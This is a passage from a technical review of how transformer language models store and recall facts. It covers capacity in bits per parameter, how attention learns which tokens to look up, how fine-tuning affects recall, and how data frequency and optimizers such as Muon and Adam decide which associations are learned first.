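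Another way to edit facts is to replace the whole layer. *MLPs are Hebbians* did this to change 10 percent of the facts in a one-layer transformer trained on sentences about books and their authors. The replacement scored 0.999, compared with 0.550 for the best method that modifies existing weights, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success on the edited facts, paraphrases and unedited facts. Replacement avoids the damage that accumulates when a language model is edited repeatedly, but it requires a complete list of the facts in the layer, which nobody has for a pretrained model.

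### Measuring bits per parameter

Experiments on whole transformers usually measure capacity in bits, because facts differ in how much information they contain. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography listed random attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, which together contain 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

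The number of bits a model has stored is calculated from its loss on the facts. Identifying one university out of 300 takes 8.2 bits. If the model assigns the correct university a probability of one half, it still lacks one bit, so it has stored 7.2 bits. When the training text contained each fact 1,000 times, models with between one million and half a billion parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures per fact, the figure was about 1 bit per parameter.

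In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on text with no patterns. Each sequence was 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. If a trained model's total loss on a sequence is 200 bits, the model has stored the other 504. Stored information rose with the number of sequences, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with up to about 20 million parameters.

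*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied this method to fine-tuning. Updating all the weights of a small pretrained model stored 3.95 bits per parameter. LoRA adapters, which freeze the original weights and add a trainable product of two thin matrices to some of them, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

| Measurement | Data | Bits per parameter |
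|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit training | Random tokens | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit training | Random tokens | 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA | Random tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |

### Why the figures differ

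The experiments count different information. Morris and colleagues count every token, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, although their models also have to learn the surrounding sentences. The type of task matters too. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers trained on random labels, though capacity again grew roughly in proportion to size.

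Training time has a large effect in all these experiments. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Morris and colleagues' largest dataset had eight million sequences, and the model saw each one only about 256 times. It stored little more than half as much as it did from smaller datasets. Since gradient descent may also miss the best weights, all these figures are lower bounds on what the architecture could store.

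Numerical precision matters less. In Morris and colleagues' measurements, going from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised average capacity by only 9 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained weights to 8 bits with almost no loss of facts, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

### Why a linear trend doesn't identify the mechanism

If a scheme uses a fixed number of weights per fact, the number of facts it can store grows linearly with the number of weights. This is true even of one neuron per fact if d stays the same, because each fact then uses 2d weights. The slope is therefore more informative than the linearity. With d = 768, a neuron that stored one university would use 1,536 weights for 8.2 bits, or 0.005 bits per weight. The measured capacity is 2 bits per parameter, so a scheme this inefficient can't be the main method of storage.

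The slope doesn't show which of the more efficient schemes a model uses, though. Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers from some models, and these still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. This agrees with the theory that attention can store facts too. With 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, so feed-forward layers may mainly help models learn facts faster.

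Results for LoRA adapters only partly fit this interpretation. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those on feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and those on attention layers stored 2.03. The ratio of feed-forward to attention storage fell from 1.9 to 1.5 as training increased from 16,000 to 256,000 steps, but the attention adapters still stored much less. Adapters also have to work through frozen layers, which may limit attention adapters more than feed-forward ones.

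A single linear matrix stores too little to explain the measured slopes. With fixed random embeddings, it holds about 0.7 bits per entry at the theoretical limit, or perhaps 1.1 at d = 1,000 if the conjectured correction is right. Transformers trained for a long time on biographies or random tokens store two to five times as much per parameter. Nonlinear layers and trained embeddings might both contribute to the difference.

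Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that the number of facts a transformer can hold grows linearly with its number of weights. They trained one-layer transformers to memorize between 45 and 49,920 random facts, tuned the training settings for each size, and showed the model every fact up to 40,000 times. The smallest embedding dimension that worked grew as the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of weights outside the embedding table grew as the square of that logarithm. They argue that earlier studies found a linear trend because the models were trained too briefly and tuned too little.

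Better training probably explains part of the difference, but the lower bound still applies. At a fixed precision, so few weights could not hold that many random facts. In these experiments, training also changed the embeddings, and the embedding table grew with the number of facts, so most of the information must be in the embeddings. The result is compatible with capacity growing linearly with the total number of parameters.

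### From random facts to ordinary text

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Ordinary training data makes this hard to achieve. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the useless text. With 1,000 exposures, the amount stored fell only by a factor of 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token limited the drop at 100 exposures to a factor of two.

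*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that language models have room for orders of magnitude fewer random facts than their parameter counts suggest, because most of their capacity goes to structured knowledge. This complicates estimating the size of closed models from how many facts they know, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in factual knowledge if one saw rare facts more often or trained on cleaner data.

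## How does a transformer learn which tokens to look up?

To recall a fact, a transformer needs a stored association and must attend to the few tokens that retrieve it, since most of a text is irrelevant to any given fact. The model has to learn both together during training. The gradient for a key-query matrix depends on how much the loss would change if the head attended to one token instead of another. While the output-value matrix is still zero, the head writes zero whichever token it attends to, so the key-query matrix gets no gradient. Until attention learns to select tokens, the output-value matrix receives an average of the whole text.

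Training can escape this because the average still contains the relevant token. In the models researchers have analysed, the output side first learns from the average, and attention then sharpens.

### From the output matrix down to the first layer

Bietti and colleagues tracked this process in their trigger-character task, where the character that follows each trigger stays the same within a sequence but can change between sequences. Two-layer transformers do far better on this task than one-layer ones. They reached over 99 percent accuracy when the same characters were triggers throughout training, and 95 percent when the triggers varied.

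The two-layer solution is the induction head, which stores the three sets of pairs described in an earlier section. Bietti and colleagues show how three gradient steps could write these pairs, starting at the output and working back toward the input. They assume that all tokens are equally common and that each sequence has one trigger and ends when the trigger appears a second time, as in the story where "Miso" follows "cat".

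Gradient descent learns the output matrix first. Both layers still attend uniformly, so the matrix's input is roughly the average of all the token embeddings in the sequence. The gradient step links each output embedding u_k to the difference between the average input when k is the answer and the average input overall. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens and each sequence has 100. When the answer is "Miso", that token must already be in the sequence, so it makes up about 1 percent of the input, compared with 0.01 percent over all sequences. Other tokens are about equally common in both averages, so they nearly cancel. The step therefore links "Miso" in the input to "Miso" in the output.

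The model still can't answer, because it adds up the scores from every token in the sequence and "Miso" is only one of about a hundred candidates. But moving the second layer's attention towards "Miso" would now reduce the loss, so that layer's key-query matrix gets a useful gradient.

This second step links the current token, "cat", to whatever distinguishes the position of "Miso" from the other positions. Suppose "cat" is at positions 5 and 20 and "Miso" is at position 6. The first layer still copies a uniform mixture of all tokens so far to each position. "cat" makes up 1/6 (0.167) of the mixture at position 6, compared with an average of 0.078 across the 20 positions. Because its share at position 6 is above average, the step stores the pair that the induction head needs, from "cat" to the remapped copy of "cat". Other tokens in the mixture vary from sequence to sequence and largely average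 out.

The second layer now attends to every position from the first "cat" onwards, because the mixture at each of those positions includes "cat". The third step fixes this by strengthening the first layer's link from position t to position t − 1. The link grows in proportion to how often a trigger first appears at t − 1, because position t then holds the answer.

To test the order in which the matrices learn, Bietti and colleagues froze some of them for the first 300 steps of training. The output matrix learned the right pairs while both key-query matrices stayed random, but the key-query matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been trained. The second layer's key-query matrix learned more easily with the first layer's frozen than the first layer's did with the second's frozen, though training them together worked better still. In the first layer, links for the first 64 positions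 formed much faster than links for later positions. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to triggers usually first appearing early in a sequence.

The derivation assumes unlimited data, training one matrix at a time, and a vocabulary much larger than the sequence length. The experiments still produced the predicted order with a vocabulary of only 65 characters and sequences of 256, so the order seems to hold under broader conditions than the proof covers.

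When the model also had a feed-forward layer, it learned the ordinary character-pair frequencies first. These depend only on the current token, so the model could learn them without using attention to look up other tokens. The output matrix also improved early, but accuracy on the triggers rose only later, as the slower key-query matrices improved. Training data with few triggers, or only rare ones, appeared to slow the output matrix's learning because it contained fewer copied tokens. Varying the triggers appeared to slow the key-query matrices, which then had more tokens to store.

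### Why the relation comes before the subject

In the trigger task, the answer is somewhere in the text. In factual recall it isn't, and attention has to find two tokens, the subject and the relation. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* analyses how a single attention head learns to do this when noise tokens surround both. To make the mathematics tractable, it removes the softmax from attention and gives every token a perpendicular embedding. The score of answer a is then

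sum over tokens z in the prompt of K(z) O(a, z)

Here K(z) is the attention score of token z, and O(a, z) is the score that the output-value matrix gives to answer a for that token. Under gradient flow they change as follows:

dO(a, z)/dt = K(z) g(a, z)

dK(z)/dt = sum over a of O(a, z) g(a, z)

The factor g(a, z) is an average over all prompts. Each prompt contributes the number of times z appears in it, multiplied by the error on answer a. This error is one if a is correct and zero otherwise, minus the model's probability for a.

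These equations are the simplest form of the joint problem. K and O each grow at a rate proportional to the other, so if both are zero, neither changes. If both start small, they grow exponentially, and they stay in step because K(z)² minus the sum over a of O(a, z)² is constant throughout training.

While the weights are small, each token's weights grow at a rate equal to the token's frequency multiplied by the distance between the distribution of answers that go with it and a uniform distribution. If there are many more subjects than relations, each relation appears in far more prompts than each subject does, so the relation's weights grow faster. The weights for noise tokens hardly grow, because these tokens carry no information about the answer.

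The paper's experiment had 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation. If all of these are equally common, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.077 for a relation and 0.029 for a subject. By the time a relation's weights have grown 1,000-fold, a subject's have grown only 14-fold.

The model therefore first learns which answers each relation allows. With D equally common answers per relation, its loss plateaus at log D. In the experiment, the loss starts near log 32 (3.47), plateaus at log 8 (2.08), and then falls towards zero. During the plateau, a model asked for the capital of France would name the capital of a random country. The paper calls this a form of hallucination, since the answer is plausible but belongs to the wrong subject.

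The pause ends because the subjects' weights keep growing, and the paper proves that the loss eventually reaches zero. The proof assumes that no two relations share an answer. Each wrong answer then never goes with this subject or never goes with this relation, so the model can lower the score the answer gets from that token without harming other predictions. Without this assumption, a model that only adds up scores can fail permanently, as it did with Ada's and Ben's places of birth and death.

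The theorem's account of the pause assumes equally common facts, very small starting weights, a large set of noise tokens and at least 8R sqrt(2D) subjects, where R is the number of relations and D is the number of answers per relation. With 4 relations and 8 answers each, the minimum is 128 subjects. The experiment had only 16, but the pause still occurred. A second experiment restored the softmax and used random embeddings. At an intermediate stage, the head gave almost all its probability to answers that fitted the relation, but many of those answers didn't fit the subject.

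### The same plateau in a full transformer

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a similar plateau in an ordinary eight-layer transformer with 44 million non-embedding parameters. They trained it on invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. To test whether the model had learned facts rather than memorized sentences, they measured its loss on each person's attributes in wordings it had not seen for that person.

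The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was overall. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest level possible without information about individuals, which is the counterpart of log D. After that, it began to learn who had which attributes. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates, model sizes and batch sizes, and even when a recurrent layer replaced attention.

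To find out what changes during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model at several points in its training. They trained new models from scratch, each using the attention patterns of a saved model. Patterns from later in the plateau generally made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the saved model attended mostly to the words that express the type of attribute and little to the person's name. Attention to names then rose throughout the plateau.

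This fits the theory's order of relation first, then subject. But the plateau plays a different role in the two models. In the small model, every subject has its own attention score, which grows together with that subject's answers, and learning about one subject doesn't help with another. In the full transformer, attending to names is a skill that applies to every person. Zucchet and colleagues argue that this skill is the bottleneck. Until the model learns it, the errors on an attribute spread backwards over irrelevant tokens and don't reach the name, where the feed-forward layers could store the association. The experiment with borrowed attention patterns is strong evidence for this, because it changes attention directly.

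It is less clear why more people should make the plateau longer if the skill is shared. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations. Either the weights are at a point where the loss is nearly flat, or the model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can link the attributes to that person. They think the plateau's near-proportional growth with the number of people supports the second. However, the small model's equations also predict proportional growth, even though they assume unlimited data, because each subject's weights grow at a rate proportional to its frequency. The growth alone therefore isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The joint problem may connect the two, because attending to a name only helps once the model has stored something about that person, and with more people, each one comes up less often.

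### Limited data and overlapping embeddings

These analyses assume unlimited data, perpendicular embeddings or both. Vural and colleagues assume neither. In their task, each sequence consists of T random tokens, one of which determines the answer through a fixed one-to-one mapping. An extra vector, the trigger, marks that token, as if an earlier layer had flagged it. The model must learn to attend to the trigger and to store n associations, one for each token in the vocabulary.

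Training takes three gradient steps on P sequences, starting from zero matrices:

1. A small step on the output-value matrix while attention is still uniform. This writes faint associations from averaged inputs.
2. A large step on the key-query matrix, which uses those associations to find the trigger.
3. A large step on the output-value matrix, whose input is now mostly the right token.

The third step is easy if the second has worked. For the second step, the trigger's score has to exceed the scores that other tokens get by accident. Up to logarithmic factors, the condition is

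1/(n T²) > 1/(P d sqrt(T) min(d, T)) + 1/(P sqrt(n d) min(d, T)) + 1/(P d sqrt(m))

The left side is the signal. It contains T² because uniform attention dilutes the informative token to 1/T of the average in both the first and second steps. The first term on the right comes from chance patterns in a finite set of sequences. The second arises because random token embeddings don't average exactly to zero, though a normalization layer might correct this. The third is noise from the m random neurons of a feed-forward layer, so it is absent in an attention-only model.

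All the noise terms shrink as either the number of training sequences P or the embedding dimension d grows, so more data can make up for fewer dimensions, and vice versa. With fewer dimensions, the embeddings overlap more, so a chance pattern in the training sequences adds more attention to tokens that merely resemble the ones in the pattern. Averaging over more sequences removes these chance effects. When sequences are short, the signal is strong enough to outweigh this noise, and the model can reach the best possible capacity with about n log n sequences, roughly the number it needs to see every token once. Longer sequences weaken the signal, so the model needs either more data or more dimensions.

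The table shows how large d² must be for a model with attention alone. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Sequence length | Training sequences | d² in theory | d² measured | d for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sqrt(n) | n log n | n | about n | 100 |
| n | n log n | n² | n^2.02 | 10,000 |
| n | n^1.5 | n^1.33 | n^1.42 | 464 |

In the second row, d is as large as the number of tokens, so superposition doesn't reduce the dimension needed. The measurements support the theory's exponents, but the measured dimension is the one at which accuracy reached 10 to 15 percent, which is far from reliable recall.

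A wider feed-forward layer can make up for a smaller embedding dimension d. When the noise from the layer's random neurons dominates, d sqrt(m) has to stay above a fixed level, so halving d requires quadrupling the number of neurons m, which doubles the number of weights.

Vural and colleagues also trained the attention-only model beyond three steps, using Adam for 16 passes through the data. Its capacity came close to the best possible even on long sequences, although shorter sequences and more data still helped. The exponents in the table therefore overstate what longer training needs.

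They also give a lower bound, to show that the trade-off isn't specific to their three steps. Any method that accesses the data only through noisy versions of the averages that attention produces at the start of training fails if P is below about n × min(1, T/d²). When d² is above T, this bound again combines data and dimension in a product. But the bound never exceeds n, and about n sequences are needed just for every token to appear, so it doesn't prove that long sequences require the extra data in the table.

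### Finding stored facts with a few examples

Fine-tuning can separate the two problems, since a pretrained model already stores many facts. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* studies the extreme case, in which a frozen feed-forward layer stores every fact and fine-tuning changes only attention. The prompt contains two examples of an unnamed relation and a new subject, such as "Ada, Paris; Ben, London; Cleo". The model must first name the relation, then give Cleo's answer.

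Suppose again that Ada and Ben were each born in the city where the other died. The examples then fit birthplace and not place of death. But if attention gives all four tokens equal weight, the feed-forward layer receives the same sum for both relations. With a squared activation function, the score of birthplace minus the score of place of death is proportional to

(v_Ada − v_Ben)(v_Paris − v_London)

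where each v is the attention on that token. The difference is zero when all four are equal. It is positive if the head attends more to Ada and Paris than to Ben and London, and negative if it prefers Ada and London.

Fine-tuning finds the solution in two stages. Attention first moves away from the tokens that don't help to identify the relation, which leaves two candidates tied. A small random change to the weights then breaks the tie, and gradient descent increases the attention on one matching pair. The number of examples needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects, and eight were often enough in the experiments. Storing random facts takes far more examples, because the model has to see each fact at least once.

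The result depends on favourable conditions. The training data includes the relation as an intermediate step, and without that step this model can get at most a third of the answers right. In the theory, training also adjusts only the attention between positions, so the model has nothing to learn about individual tokens. The same attention pattern still appeared when the researchers pretrained the feed-forward layer instead of constructing it.

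### How fine-tuning can hide a fact

Attention can also learn the wrong pattern from true examples. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) analyses a one-layer transformer that stores facts in its value matrix W and then learns to answer questions. Each question consists of a subject and a new token q for the type of question, such as "occupation". The paper defines the salience of a fact with subject s and answer a as u_a^T W e_s. Salience tends to grow with the number of times the fact appeared in pretraining.

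A fine-tuning step changes the key-query matrix by a multiple of

(r_s − r_q)(e_s − e_q) e_q^T

Here r_s is the amount by which the subject token favours the correct answer over the model's current guess, and r_q is the same amount for the question token. If the fact has high salience, r_s is larger and attention moves towards the subject. If it has low salience, the question token may predict the answer better, since "actor" is a reasonable guess for anyone's occupation. Attention then moves towards the question token, and the part of the update containing e_q e_q^T affects every question of this type, whoever it is about.

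Facts with low salience need more attention on the subject token to be retrieved. Suppose the correct answer is "chemist", but the question token favours "actor" by 2. A subject token that favours "chemist" by 10 needs more than 17 percent of the attention for the correct answer to win, while one that favours it by 1 needs more than 67 percent. After fine-tuning on obscure people, the value matrix still contains both facts, but the less salient one may no longer reach the output.

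Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama language model. They fine-tuned it only on questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", then tested it on questions on the same topics with other answers. One training set was about well-known subjects and the other about obscure ones. Accuracy was 44.5 percent after training on the well-known subjects, 37.4 percent after training on the obscure ones, and 20.1 percent without fine-tuning. The model trained on well-known subjects also attended more to the subject's tokens, as the theory predicts.

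Both training sets had the same answers and types of question, so neither can explain the gap. The test can't distinguish weakly stored facts from facts the model never learned, because nobody checked what it knew about the obscure subjects. The gap also appeared in a simulation where pretraining had included every fact, and it shrank with longer pretraining. In a history test with Llama, training on the half of the questions that the model found most familiar gave 61.4 percent accuracy, compared with 58.8 percent for the whole set and 55.6 percent for the less familiar half.

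Fine-tuning on entirely new facts causes a different kind of damage. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model started with confident wrong predictions about the new people, which it had to unlearn. It had made such predictions about people it hadn't been trained on ever since it first learned facts about individuals. Mixing in old biographies helped the lost knowledge return but didn't prevent the initial drop.

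The most likely cause this time is interference between stored pairs, not attention. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a small feed-forward network with no attention reproduced the main effects. The contrast with Ghosal and colleagues probably comes from the format of the data. Their questions contained a token that attention had never been trained on, whereas the new biographies had the same format as the old ones, so the model already attended to the right tokens.

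## How do data frequency and the optimizer decide what is stored first?

Plain gradient descent stores frequent associations first, because each association's weight in the matrix initially grows in proportion to its frequency. The optimizer Muon makes these weights more equal, so it stores rare associations much sooner. In theory, one Muon step can store about d times as many associations as one step of gradient descent, although gradient descent later catches up. In experiments, language models also learned rare facts faster with Muon than with Adam, the more common optimizer.

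### The cost of leaving out rare items

Suppose the i-th most common input has probability C i^(−a), where C makes the probabilities add up to one. If a memory stores the k most frequent items and fails on all others, its error is the total probability of the others. With an unlimited number of items and a above 1, this is

error = sum over i > k of C i^(−a) ≈ C k^(1−a) / (a − 1)

When a = 1.5, the error is 24 percent after storing 10 items, 7.6 percent after 100 and 0.8 percent after 10,000. Cutting the error tenfold therefore requires storing 100 times as many items.

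Limited training data also excludes rare items. In T examples, item i appears about T p(i) times, so the data probably includes the items with probability above 1/T, which are roughly the T^(1/a) most frequent. Setting k to T^(1/a) gives an error of about T^(−1+1/a), or T^(−1/3) for a = 1.5.

### How the weights of the stored pairs change the error

In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023) studied how the error depends on the weight q_i that a matrix gives to each stored pair. They used random embeddings and had many inputs share a few outputs, so the matrix can hold only about d associations.

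The correct score for input i is about q_i. Other pairs add interference with random signs, of about sqrt((sum over k of q_k²)/d). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the memory therefore retrieves item i if

q_i² > (1/d) × sum over k of q_k²

If the weights are proportional to frequency, the sum depends almost entirely on the first few items and stays close to a constant. The condition becomes i^(−2a) > 1/d, so the memory retrieves about d^(1/(2a)) items. If the k most frequent items have equal weight and the rest have none, the sum is k, and the memory retrieves all k items as long as k is below d. The table applies this to d = 1,000 and a = 1.5.

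| Weights | Items retrieved | Error | How the error shrinks with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to frequency | 10 | 24% | d^(−1/6) |
| Proportional to the square root of frequency | 100 | 7.6% | d^(−1/3) |
| Equal for the top d items, zero for the rest | 1,000 | 2.4% | d^(−1/2) |

Equal weights would be even worse than frequency weights here, because with an unlimited number of items, the interference would drown out every signal. Cabannes and colleagues also prove that the exponent in the last row is the best possible, since for any choice of weights, some assignment of outputs to inputs gives an error of at least order d^(1−a).

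In simulations with 100 inputs, 5 outputs and a = 2, weighting items by frequency gave an error that fell as d^(−1/4), as predicted. Weighting the top d/8 items equally gave an error that fell as 1/d until all the items fit.

When both the matrix and the data are limited, the two errors add up:

error ≈ d^(1−a) + T^(−1+1/a)

For a = 2 and d = 1,000, the two terms are equal at about a million examples. Beyond that, more data hardly helps unless the matrix also grows.

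*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) adds a third term, k^(1−a), for training data that contains only the k most frequent items. Text written by another language model can lack the rarer items, because that model learned from a limited sample and may also avoid unlikely words. If that model learned from a million examples with a = 1.5, its text covers only about the 10,000 most frequent items. A new model trained on this text has an error of at least about 0.8 percent on the original distribution, however much of the text it trains on.

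### Word frequencies have an exponent near one

These formulas require the exponent a to be above 1, but Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 for the words in the text collections WikiText-2 and OpenWebText. At such exponents, rare words together make up a large part of the text, and the size of the vocabulary matters.

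Their model predicts the next word from a random d-dimensional embedding of the current one, using squared loss and the best possible weights. They compare it with an unrestricted table of word pairs. With enough data, the share of word i's predictions that the model captures is p(i)/(p(i) + ν), where the number ν satisfies

sum over i of p(i)/(p(i) + ν) = d

The dimension d is thus divided among the words, with those much more common than ν getting almost a full unit each and much rarer ones getting almost nothing. For a above 1, the excess loss falls as d^(1−a), the same rate as with the best weights in the previous model. For a = 1 and a vocabulary of N words, it is proportional to log(N/d)/log N when d is much smaller than N. With 50,000 words and d = 1,000, about 36 percent of the initial excess loss remains. For a below 1, the loss in the limit of large vocabularies hardly falls until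 d is a sizeable fraction of N.

The predictions closely matched experiments on subsets of both text collections, which is good evidence that the theory describes real word frequencies. But the task was only to predict the next word from the current one, and the frequencies of facts could follow a different exponent.

### Why gradient descent favours frequent pairs

The first step of gradient descent on a large batch weights pairs by frequency, the least efficient choice in the table above, and later steps even out the weights. Cabannes and colleagues describe this for training on one example at a time. If there are M outputs and little interference, each time the model sees a pair, its weight q changes to

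q + γ/(1 + exp(q)/M)

where γ is the step size. Suppose M = 5, and compare a pair seen 1,000 times with one seen once. For γ = 0.01, the first pair ends up with about 420 times the weight of the second. For γ = 10, the ratio is only 1.3, because a single example is almost enough to learn either pair.

Large steps therefore help the matrix store rare pairs, but they risk the loss spikes described earlier. In the simulations, larger steps and smaller batches usually lowered the error. Cabannes and colleagues suggest starting with large steps while the matrix has room and reducing them later. Adam also lowered the error when batches were large, which they attribute to the way it rescales the gradient.

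The number of training steps can impose the same limit as the number of examples. With perpendicular embeddings and squared loss, the error on an item i that appears with probability p(i) shrinks roughly as exp(−p(i)t), so after t small steps the model has learned the items whose probability is above 1/t. If p(i) is proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1, the remaining error is about t^(−1+1/a). Enoch and Dohmatob credit this law to a 2025 analysis by Frederik Kunstner and Francis Bach.

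### How Muon raises rare pairs

Any matrix G can be written as a sum of outer products

G = sum over r of s_r x_r y_r^T

in which the vectors x_r have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors y_r. The positive numbers s_r are the singular values. Muon takes the gradient of a weight matrix, usually averaged over recent steps, and replaces all its singular values by nearly equal ones before applying the update. It computes this approximately with a few matrix multiplications.

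If the embeddings are perpendicular and one pair has frequency 0.9 and another 0.1, the first update of gradient descent is approximately 0.9 u_1 e_1^T + 0.1 u_2 e_2^T. The two frequencies are the singular values. Muon replaces both with 1, so its update is u_1 e_1^T + u_2 e_2^T, which gives both pairs the same weight.

When there are more associations than dimensions, Muon can't give each one its own direction. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) analyze this case in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, assuming random embeddings, a separate output for every input, and *a* > 1. Their argument for one step on unlimited data, again leaving out constants and logarithms, is as follows.

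1. In gradient descent, item i has a signal of i^(−a). The most frequent items add interference of about 1/sqrt(d) to its wrong scores. The step therefore retrieves item i only if i is below d^(1/(2a)).
2. In the same gradient, the most frequent items take up the directions with large singular values. Many of the other singular values are around d^(−a), which is roughly the frequency of the d-th item. Muon raises these to about one, so it multiplies the signals of rare items by about d^a.
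3. After Muon's step, item i has a signal of (d/i)^a, up to a maximum of one. Wrong scores are still about 1/sqrt(d), because no singular value exceeds one. The step therefore retrieves item i if i is below d^(1 + 1/(2a)).

For a = 1.5 and d = 1,000, one step of gradient descent stores about 10 items and one Muon step stores about 10,000. The formulas predict growth with d better than they predict exact counts. Doubling d multiplies the number of stored items by 1.26 for gradient descent and by 2.5 for Muon. In simulations with 100,000 items, the number stored grew at close to the predicted rates for both methods.

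After a single update, Muon stores more items than the space has dimensions. Kim and colleagues also argue informally that no other rule that rescales each singular value separately can do much better in one step.

### The match with Newton's method

Newton's method also uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. A matrix with d² entries has d⁴ second derivatives, or a trillion for d = 1,000, so the full method is usually impractical for neural networks. Kim and colleagues prove that one Muon step, which uses only the gradient, stores as many items as one Newton step, up to logarithmic factors.

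This equality depends on embeddings that vary equally in all directions. Newton's method corrects for uneven variation, but Muon doesn't. When Kim and colleagues made the input embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, Newton's method kept its predicted capacity, but Muon's capacity fell. This matters for language models because their trained embeddings, unlike random ones, are not evenly spread.

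### Why Muon needs large batches

An optimizer can't store an item that is missing from the batch. In a batch of B examples, only the most frequent items, about B^(1/a) of them, are likely to appear. At the critical batch size, this number reaches the capacity of one step, and a larger batch no longer helps. The critical batch size is about sqrt(d) for gradient descent and d^(a + 1/2) for Muon. The table shows the number of items stored in one step for a = 1.5 and d = 1,000.

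| Batch size | Gradient descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

With small batches, Muon has no advantage over gradient descent in this model. Simulations of one step were consistent with this, as the two methods stored similar numbers of items up to a batch size of about 100. With larger batches, the number levelled off for gradient descent but kept rising for Muon.

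The formula for the critical batch size is not a reliable guide for whole networks, because a small transformer behaved differently. Kim and colleagues trained two-layer models to copy the token that had followed the same trigger earlier in the text, which an induction head can do. Muon reached nearly perfect accuracy after 1,024 steps with smaller batches than Adam or gradient descent needed. The researchers suggest that seeing each item in the batch was not the main obstacle in this task.

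### Why the advantage fades

To study several steps, Kim and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that items the memory already retrieves no longer contribute to the gradient, while all other items contribute at their full frequency. The table gives the number of stored items as a power of d for a = 1.5 and unlimited data, so an exponent of 1 means about d items.

| Steps | Gradient descent | Muon |
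|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.87 |

From its fourth step, gradient descent follows the same course as Muon, three steps behind. Both approach a capacity exponent of 2, the best any matrix can achieve, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Once the most frequent items have dropped out of the gradient, the remaining items have more similar frequencies, so the gradient's singular values are closer together and Muon has less to equalize.

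Gradient descent keeps up only if its step size grows steadily, by a factor of about 32 per step in the first three steps of this example. Kim and colleagues found such a schedule numerically unstable, so the comparison overstates how well gradient descent works in practice.

The simplification is also a weakness, because some items in real training are half learned. There is still no full proof for the exact updates. But in simulations of those updates with 250,000 items, Muon's exponents mostly matched the theory over the first few steps, and its capacity approached the order of d² after many more steps. Kim and colleagues also cite a benchmark of language-model optimizers in which Muon's lead over AdamW, a common version of Adam, narrowed in longer runs.

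### Muon and Adam in language models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested which parts of a transformer benefit from Muon. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. The last column shows what share of the difference between all-Adam and full Muon training each combination recovered.

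| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 3.702 | 62% |
| Value, output and both feed-forward matrices | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of these | 3.565 | 100% |

The query and key matrices have as many parameters as the value and output matrices, so size doesn't explain why they benefit less from Muon. Wang and colleagues conclude that Muon helps most where the model stores associations. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because query and key matrices can store associations too, as in an induction head. The matrices that benefited most also differ from the query and key matrices in other ways, such as sending their outputs directly into the residual stream.

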